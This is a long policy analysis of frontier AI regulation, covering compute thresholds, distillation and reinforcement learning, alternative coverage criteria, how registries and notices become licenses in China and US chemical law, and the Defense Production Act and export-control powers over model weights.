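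Forecasters had expected more models to cross the threshold sooner. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI calculated that the largest models would pass 10^26 operations in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. It later projected that ten notable models would be above the threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI warned that if that happened, regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

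Public statements about how much compute the models of 2026 used differ widely. In late November, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks said a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about 100 times too low to single out leading models, which he associated with roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

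Kaplan knows how Anthropic trained its models, so his disclosure is better evidence about Claude than any outside estimate. It does not show how much compute other companies used, and "most" does not mean all. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold would still cover the top of Anthropic's range but leave out models that were at the frontier only months earlier.

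The disclosure also affects which clusters must be reported. Suppose a developer can build a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 operations. A cluster a tenth as fast as the order's reporting threshold could train that model in about 145 days at 40% of full speed, and the developer would not have had to report either the cluster or the model.

### Why less compute now goes further

Better algorithms are the main reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that they cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have taken about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and less than 5 × 10^23 after three. This is an extrapolation, and progress may be slower for some dangerous abilities than for others. But even if efficiency only tripled each year,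 the same ability would have taken less than 4 × 10^24 operations by October 2026.

There is reason to lower the threshold over time because of these gains, and to raise it because growing budgets push more models over it. No single threshold can meet both aims for long.

Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between a model's size and its ability. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as math problems or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

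A comparison of individual companies offers some support for this explanation, though the timing does not prove it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research.

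Kaplan's data show more directly how much a model's capabilities can change after pretraining. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

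California's law counts the operations used for reinforcement learning. Its definition of a frontier model, which the California Department of Technology must review every year, covers the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." Counting this later training closes one loophole, but it would not have brought most of the 2026 Claude models above 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that the company's figures already included training after the first stage, as backslashN noted.

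Distillation can also keep a capable model below the threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on its answers, and the student can acquire much of the teacher's skill. Suppose a teacher with one trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training text. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on that text takes only 6 × 10^24 operations. Generating the text takes another 2 × 10^25, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is about a quarter of the threshold. The teacher's own training may have exceeded 10^26 operations, but a rule that counts each model separately will not include it in the student's total.

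Developers and users can also use more compute after training. At the same two operations per parameter, the teacher needs about 2 × 10^15 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and 100 times as many if it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. The extra reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Training compute is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looks only at that number cannot tell what the model will do when a user lets it reason for hours.

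### The debate over thresholds in 2024

Researchers anticipated some of these problems while the order was still in force. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Newer, smaller models were already outperforming much larger ones from about a year earlier. Hooker objected that governments had not justified the numbers they chose, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the technology changed and combining them with other measures of risk.

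Heim and Koessler accepted that compute was a crude measure, so they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, not as the sole basis for judging whether a model was safe to release. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and the precautions it needed would depend on other evidence, such as tests of its abilities.

Their defense answers the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, because closer review will clear them. It is less helpful for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach that review. A first filter therefore has to be set low enough to include nearly every model of concern. For the Claude models of 2026, 10^26 was too high, which supports Hooker's warning about fixed numbers. A filter at 10^25 would have included more of them, though Anthropic has not published how far below 10^26 each model was.

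### Other ways to decide which models to cover

California's law lists qualities that the state should consider when it revises its definitions. According to the California Department of Technology, developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the rules will cover them, and the test should be simple and have a result that outsiders can verify. These are sensible standards for comparing the alternatives, as long as we also require the test to identify the dangerous models.

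| Basis for coverage | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Yes, with access to company records | Efficient models stay below the line |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Testers may fail to bring out an ability |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | Only with a shared method of measurement | Leaves out gains from reinforcement learning |
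| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, through financial audits | A small firm can build or obtain a dangerous model |

Capability tests address the danger most directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. Testers might then ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model's help and some without. If 5 of 50 succeed without the model and 15 of 50 with it, the model has tripled the success rate, but officials still have to decide how large an increase is too much.

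Such tests come too late for a duty that begins when a company plans a model. They can also give false reassurance, because a weak result may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions or too little time. A company that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive not to test thoroughly. If a legal duty depends on the result, someone other than the developer should probably run or supervise the test.

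Pretraining loss became a serious candidate in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed common limits based partly on them. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.)

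Kaplan objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and that limiting loss could push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so their numbers are not directly comparable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) warned that developers could manipulate loss. It suggested that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and look weaker than it was.

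Lawmakers can instead regulate the company and ignore the size of each model. A Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Such a rule handles distillation well because a large company cannot escape it by releasing a small model. It also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting weights or reporting incidents. But it does not identify which models are dangerous, and it misses a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

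Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that AI companies disclose how they divide all their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They aimed to slow the development of new capabilities, but a regulator could also use the disclosures to see which companies were doing the most frontier research, even when none of their models crossed a threshold. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) target an activity and would give the state the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

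### Errors matter more when permission is at stake

A reporting rule can cover many harmless models without doing much harm, because each company spends some staff time on the report and then carries on as planned. A licensing rule that covers a harmless model keeps it off the market until officials decide, and takes up reviewers who could be examining a dangerous one. In October 2026, Sacks warned that an Anthropic-written bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection therefore deserves more weight for licensing than for reporting.

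Missing a dangerous model is harmful under either notification or licensing, but it is more likely under licensing because developers have more to gain by staying below the threshold. For example, if the developer of the model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens cut the data to 16 trillion tokens, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. Few companies would weaken a model to avoid sending BIS a quarterly email, but some might do it to avoid a licensing review that could last months and end in a refusal.

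Licensing also requires more precise measurement. BIS could have asked a company near the threshold for its figures and accepted a rough answer, because an error would have meant only a missed report. An agency that denies a license must be able to defend its count, perhaps in court. Outside estimates that are off by a factor of two cannot distinguish 8 × 10^25 operations from 1.2 × 10^26, so the agency would need access to the company's training records and clear rules about which operations to count.

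A law could reduce these problems by using different criteria for notification and licensing. Developers might have to report any model above a low compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, but need a license to release it only if testing found a specified dangerous ability. Developers of harmless models would then have to do little more than file a report, and they could no longer avoid scrutiny by training on slightly less data. A license to train could not depend on such testing, because the model would not yet exist. The regulator would have to rely on the planned compute and on what the company's earlier models could do.

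## How can a duty to notify turn into a license?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July 2023, three months before the executive order, proposed reporting so that regulators could learn about frontier models. It also discussed licensing as one way to make developers follow safety standards. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which such rules would cover. Not every author necessarily endorsed every claim, and one, Sara Hooker, later criticized compute thresholds.

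### Where notification fits in the 2023 plan

The plan responds to three problems. First, a model's dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and stay hidden until thorough testing reveals them. Second, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, because users get around safeguards and the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on the context. Third, models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it.

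Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts, developers and civil society would write safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would gain "visibility" into what developers were doing through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. Notification gives regulators this kind of visibility. The government would then ensure that developers complied with the standards, and licensing is one way to do that.

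Licensing was also only one option for compliance. Companies could certify themselves, or an agency could penalize those that broke the standards. The strictest option was to require a license to release a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop it. The paper considered this justified only for the riskiest activities, when there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens disproportionate to their risks. It also called for governments to invest in better tests and expert staff, because companies can capture an agency that knows much less than they do.

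In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter summary of the plan, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was already warranted. They asked what policymakers should do, if it was not, to "prepare and pave the way for future needs". Some supporters of reporting therefore saw it as possible preparation for licensing.

The executive order supplied part of the visibility, but no binding standards and no way to enforce them.

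### Five routes from notice to permission

A government can close that gap in several ways, some of which do not need Congress.

| Route | What the government must add | Does it need a new US law? |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold defines a regulated class | A ban on acting without permission, and a penalty for breaking it | Yes, unless an existing licensing law covers the activity |
| Reports give officials expertise and a record | Staff, and a standard for judging the reports | Not for the expertise, though Congress controls the budget |
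| Test results acquire a pass mark | A required score, and a power to refuse models that miss it | Not for voluntary guidance; usually yes for a binding score |
| A waiting period becomes a review | A period when the company may not act, then a rule that it must wait for a decision | Usually yes, for both |
| Officials use other powers against companies that do not wait | A believable threat | No, if the other power lawfully applies |

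Northlight, the imaginary developer that released its model nine days before its test results were due, illustrates these routes. Northlight is above the compute threshold, so BIS already has its name and a legal definition that covers it. A later rule can impose a heavier duty on the same class of companies. Something similar happened in January 2025, when the Biden administration used a compute threshold to restrict exports of model weights. An existing definition saves lawmakers work, but Northlight remains free to release its model until someone prohibits the release.

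Officials also learn from reports which tests are informative. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote the 2023 plan with 23 others, considers this a main benefit. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a registry of frontier models as a possible "seed crystal" for whatever agencies the evidence shows are needed.

The record can also create political pressure. Suppose BIS reads in November that Northlight's model helps beginners produce a pathogen, and someone misuses the model in December. Congress will ask why BIS did nothing, and BIS will answer that it had no power to act. That answer is an argument for giving BIS the power. But several years of uneventful reports would weaken the case for licensing.

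A duty to notify can turn into a license when a law adds a binding pass mark to the tests developers report. Suppose NIST advises developers not to release a model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task from 10% to more than 15%, and Northlight measures 20% for its model. Under a reporting rule, Northlight reports the 20% and can still release the model. Its lawyers may advise against this even if the guidance is voluntary, since anyone who later sues the company could point out that the result was above the limit. If a law makes the limit binding and lets BIS refuse a model that exceeds it, Northlight needs a result of 15% or lower to get permission.

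A waiting period works differently because it gives officials time. If Northlight had to report its results on October 15 and then wait 90 days, it could not release the model before January 13. It could go ahead then if officials did nothing, but in the meantime it would have a reason to answer their questions and accept their suggestions. A small change to the statute, requiring the company to wait until officials decide, would then create a license.

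In the last route, which does not depend on the reporting rule, an agency that cannot refuse a release may control an export license or government contract that the company needs. This route is central to the dispute over 2026. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says that federal steps that year together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

### A registry can contain a license from the start

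Some registration proposals already contain an element of licensing. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers confidentially disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard, but deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that filed deceptive information could lose its registration.

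Hadfield later explained how this could serve as an "off-switch" for a model. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, perhaps every time their software called it. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

Such a registration is a license in the sense used here because a company must hold it before release. The government would grant it to anyone who made the required disclosures but could later revoke it. Anderljung and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can likewise revoke a company's registration, which effectively ends public trading in its stock. Under the 2023 executive order, by contrast, companies sent information to BIS but received nothing that BIS could withdraw.

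### How China's registry hardened

China's algorithm registry is a clear example of officials turning a filing into approval without first changing the law. In March 2022 China began requiring filings for recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, in services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company had to file within ten working days of providing the service, according to the rule quoted in Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Companies could therefore launch first and file afterward.

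The register was an ordinary administrative tool in China. Matt Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that the government keeps similar registers of construction projects, published books and car colors. Most collect only basic information and are explicitly not licensing systems.

In July 2023 the government issued rules for generative AI that required companies to follow the existing filing procedure. Sheehan found that regulators nevertheless began to treat it "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that companies gave provincial officials test accounts before launch, then adjusted their models, sometimes for several rounds, until the regulator was satisfied. Insiders agreed that the tests focused on what the models said, which under the 2023 rules had to reflect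 "core socialist values."

A pass mark followed. A standards body published draft tests in October 2023, and the final standard took effect in November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) classifies the Chinese registry as pre-market approval. A company that does not complete its filing may be unable to launch its service, or may face fines and a forced takedown. Some app stores require a registration number before they list an app. Yet Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline consultations and testing that large models go through. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice started first and that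 formal law-making may follow.

Not everyone considers this licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported, citing lawyers, that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments. Bit Wise's account suggests that Zhang and Sheehan may have been describing different procedures. The original algorithm filing still exists and is largely a formality. The more demanding procedure, which includes government testing, applies mainly to generative AI that the public can use.

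This difference is useful evidence because the same agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs both procedures under very similar legal text. It made one strict and left the other mostly alone. The most likely reason is that officials saw generative AI as a greater threat. A filing duty made it easy to add a review, but they did not add one everywhere they could.

The market has grown despite the strict procedure. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing by October 31, 2026, compared with 190 in August 2024. Another 955 applications that use models that have already passed had completed a simpler local registration. But the agency publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up or how long the others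 waited. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again.

### How Congress changed the chemical notice

The United States turned a notice into an approval through a more formal process. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a new chemical has to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice. Before 2016, the EPA had 90 days to review the notice and could intervene. If it took no action in that time, the company could start production, as Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* explains.

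In June 2016 Congress reversed the default by requiring the EPA to make a determination on each new chemical before it can go on the market, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). If the agency misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee and still make a determination. EPA (2024) later wrote into its regulations that a company may not begin manufacturing before the determination. Companies still file a "premanufacture notice," but it now works as an application.

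The EPA used to drop a chemical from review if its only concern was a lack of information. Under the new law, it must issue an order that restricts or prohibits the chemical until it knows more. Companies do not have to run any particular safety tests before they file, and few send much test data.

The 2023 AI order did not require tests either. If Congress changed an AI reporting rule the way it changed the chemical reporting rule, missing tests would become a reason to delay the model.

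The EPA was reviewing 334 notices when the new law took effect, and it restarted 135 of those reviews under the new standard. After about 90 days, it had found 22 chemicals unlikely to present an unreasonable risk and made interim findings of possible risk or insufficient information on 84. Most of the rest were incomplete or withdrawn. These figures come from a difficult transition and are weak evidence of how fast the system worked later.

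The companies behind the other 199 notices had asked the EPA to suspend the 90-day clock before the new law took effect. Some were negotiating restrictions with the agency or carrying out tests, while others were waiting for a closer review. The old law would have let them start production if the EPA had done nothing, so presumably they expected the agency to issue an order against them if they insisted on the deadline. In practice, then, many chemicals already needed the EPA's approval before Congress required it for all of them.

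### Strict registration and plain notice

The US rules for dangerous pathogens show that a "registration" system can be very strict. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess, use or transfer certain agents and toxins must register with the government. Registrants must also follow handling rules, undergo security risk assessments and submit to inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite the program as a precedent for regulating AI during development.

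Britain's register of government algorithms, by contrast, has remained a notice system. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began in 2021 as a voluntary template for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. It became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Pi and colleagues report that public bodies had published about 80 records by 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2022. No regulator reviews the records, and a department that fails to publish one can still use its algorithm.

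Britain made notification compulsory without requiring approval, but the comparison with frontier AI is loose because the British register covers the government's own tools. No outside regulator could start withholding consent, and departments do not need the register to enter a market.

### When the slippery-slope argument holds

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly welcomed the possibility that registration could lead to licensing. They called registration "an important foundational step" where policymakers wanted fuller licensing, but thought disclosure and audits might be enough. Anderljung and colleagues were also open to licensing if the risks grew and regulators had adequate standards.

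Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of the same progression in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. Loesel wrote in May 2026, when the White House was reportedly considering government review of models before release. Loesel argued that China had turned a light filing rule into control over what AI products could say, and that the United States could follow. In Loesel's view, a choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power." An administration might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why a model disagreed with federal policy.

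The cases support the warning, but they don't show that a duty to notify inevitably becomes a license. China's original algorithm filing remained largely a formality, and Britain's register never became an approval requirement. Loesel was also writing about a review before release, which is closer to a license than the 2023 reporting rule was.

Loesel preferred voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. This would avoid a formal approval requirement, but officials can pressure companies even without one. A legal analysis published by Mondaq predicted that the voluntary review in Trump's June 2026 order might become nearly mandatory, because companies that declined would risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

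The slippery-slope argument is strongest when a company needs a response from officials before it can act. Chinese companies need the regulator to accept their filing, so officials could hold up a filing until the company makes the changes they want. American chemical companies did not need formal approval before 2016, but many waited because the EPA could intervene before production began. By contrast, a company that reported under the 2023 order did not need a response before it could proceed.

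Whether a duty to notify becomes a license also depends on whether anyone can stop officials from going beyond the written rule. American companies can challenge an agency in court, so China's informal change would be harder to repeat in the United States. But a lawsuit can take months or years, and an AI developer may lose its lead over competitors if it is delayed by a few weeks. A company may therefore reasonably cooperate even if it expects to win in court.

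The argument was therefore a fairly weak objection to the 2023 order. BIS did propose to ask about more than the order listed, but the government would have needed a new law or a different existing power to refuse a model. The order also did not become harder to remove with time, since Trump revoked it less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The argument is much stronger against a mandatory waiting period, or a registry whose entries officials can suspend.

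In June 2026, officials used export controls to impose a license requirement on Anthropic, even though the reporting rule had ended and an order Trump had signed ten days earlier included a clause against mandatory licensing. Such a clause can stop officials from basing a license requirement on the order itself, but it does not take away powers they already have under other laws.

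## Could a president require licenses without a new law?

Under existing law, a president can require licenses to export some AI models, and the Biden and Trump administrations both did so. An agency can require a license to train or release a model inside the United States only if a law gives it the power to refuse permission. The dispute is over whether a few older statutes grant that power, and whether the First Amendment would allow such a license.

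### What the Defense Production Act allows

The 2023 order invoked the DPA without naming a section. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that the order relied mainly on section 705. That section lets officials collect industrial information and inspect records and property. BIS also based its proposed rule on this section.

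BIS normally uses section 705 for one-time surveys. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what was holding back 3D printing for defense, according to Newsroom America. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

The Biden administration could apply section 705 to AI because the act defines "national defense" broadly. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, traces how the definition grew. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy programs. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. A model that could help attackers shut down a power grid fits this definition fairly easily.

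Mehra nevertheless argues that Biden stretched the act. Presidents have mostly used it to obtain physical goods the country urgently needed, such as ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. A rule that collects test results does not increase the supply of anything, and Mehra objects that it addressed a speculative future threat. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

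Part of Mehra's case is weak because it relies on passages about fraud, content labeling and jobs, which come from the order's opening statements of purpose. The reporting section covers the security of model weights and tests for biological and cyber abilities. Some critics also argued that the act concerns production and not restriction, but the Institute for Law & AI considers that argument "legally dubious."

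The objection is stronger when applied to how long the duty would last. Earlier surveys described an industry at one moment, while the order required information "on an ongoing basis." When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, but it supports the view that a permanent reporting duty was unusual. Nobody had sued over the order when the Institute wrote, and the order's revocation left the question open.

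Even a court that accepted the reporting duty would not have read section 705 as authorizing licensing, because the power to require information does not include the power to prohibit an activity. The Census Bureau, for example, can require a household to report how many people live there, but it cannot limit that number.

### Could the DPA's other powers work as a license?

Title I of the DPA goes further than section 705. It lets the president make companies put certain contracts ahead of others, and its text also covers allocating materials, services and facilities for national defense. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to build a partial license from these powers. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements. It could also order a company that failed to meet them to work on something else first. For example, it could make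 Northlight, the imaginary developer, use its 60,000 chips for a defense project instead of its next model.

Both would be far more aggressive than anything recent presidents have tried. During the pandemic, officials used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from making something. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might qualify, but the release of a finished model is much harder to describe as a shortage.

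These powers also depend on Congress renewing the act, which it used to do every few years and has recently done every few months. Most of them lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them, and in December 2025 it postponed their expiry from January 30, 2026 to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that do not expire with the rest, and section 705 is not among them.

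The latest extension, in a spending law whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the president signed the law in early September. Section 705 was therefore in force in the first week of December, but it would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the powers to 2031. It would also limit the Title I contract power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill. If the House bill passes, it will be harder for a president to use Title I as a substitute for an AI license.

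### How export control law works

Unlike section 705, export law lets officials refuse permission. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department uses that power mainly through BIS's Export Administration Regulations. A company must answer several questions to find out whether it needs a license.

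The first question is whether the regulations cover the item. "Technology" includes information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Information and software that anyone can freely obtain and pass on count as "published," and the regulations generally do not cover them. This exception applies to most open-source software.

The company then checks whether BIS has put the item on the Commerce Control List, which has more than 3,000 entries, each with its own code. Some items need a license for export to any country, and others only for certain countries. BIS also restricts exports to listed companies and individuals, and exports that the seller knows or suspects will help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An item not on the Commerce Control List may therefore still need a license because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

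Finally, the company asks whether it is exporting anything. Sending a file abroad counts, and so does showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. The deemed export rule does not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Suppose BIS listed Northlight's model weights and required a license to export them to India. Northlight would need a license before copying the weights to a data center in Mumbai or giving an Indian engineer on a work visa access to them at its California office. It would not need one to give an American engineer the same access or to sell the model's services to American customers.

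BIS usually publishes a new restriction as a rule, which can take months. An is-informed letter is faster because it immediately binds the company that receives it. On August 26, 2022, BIS used such a letter to require the chipmaker Nvidia to get licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government normally keeps these letters private and aims them at specific buyers, and that a public rule often follows. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was much broader, since it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

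### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration used export law to require licenses for some model weights. Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 15, 2025, effective January 13. The rule also restricted advanced chips. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* added an entry, control number 4E091, for the weights of what the Federal Register summary calls "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models." The threshold was 10^26 operations, as in the 2023 order.

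The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes three exemptions, which left out a great deal:

- Open-weight models needed no license, whatever their training compute.
- A closed model needed no license if it was less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations.
- Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could export closed weights without applying for a license, except to countries under a US arms embargo.

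As an American company, Northlight could therefore have sent the weights of its 2 × 10^26 model to most countries without a license, though BIS required strict security for weights stored abroad. If someone then released a more powerful open-weight model, the control would no longer have covered Northlight's weights. This sensibly addressed one problem with fixed thresholds, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But the exemption for open-weight models also let a developer avoid the license by publishing the weights.

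On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule and that its staff would not enforce it. Two accounts describe the rule as already rescinded. The law firm Akin Gump titled its alert that month *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Trump rescinded it "immediately" on returning to office. The official record does not show a rescission at either time.

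GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. As of May 12, 2026, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the requirements.

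The Diffusion Rule shows that a president can attach a license to a compute threshold without a new law. But such a license may cover little. Under the rule, Northlight could have trained its model and released it to Americans without approval. The rule was also easy to undo, since a new administration set it aside with a press release.

### Does using a model remotely count as an export?

Most people never receive a model's weights. They send a question over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that export law might control in this exchange.

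| What export law would control | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees with access to them, and data centers abroad | Few, since the weights are a clear example of technology, but ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Officials have to show that an output is information someone needs for a controlled item |
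| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

The Anthropic letter appeared to rely on the broadest reading, since it treated access to a running model as needing a license. Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

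Both grounds have weaknesses. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server was not an export if the user received neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and the cloud industry had relied on them. The military intelligence provision names particular countries, but the letter covered a Canadian user as well as a Chinese one. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds, although it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

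A control on outputs would be easier to defend. If a model writes a working program for breaking into a computer system, that program may well be information needed for a controlled cyber tool. But officials would then have to specify which items they meant, which they did not do in the letter. They would also have to explain why they needed to ban every foreign user when most users don't ask for such programs. Rozenshtein points out that this depends on whether the developer's filters work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that.

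The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would close much of this gap. It would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate foreign remote access to items its regulations cover. A French company could then need a license to use a controlled model over the internet, even if no file left the United States. The bill itself would not specify which models to control, and it would not let BIS require a license for an American user.

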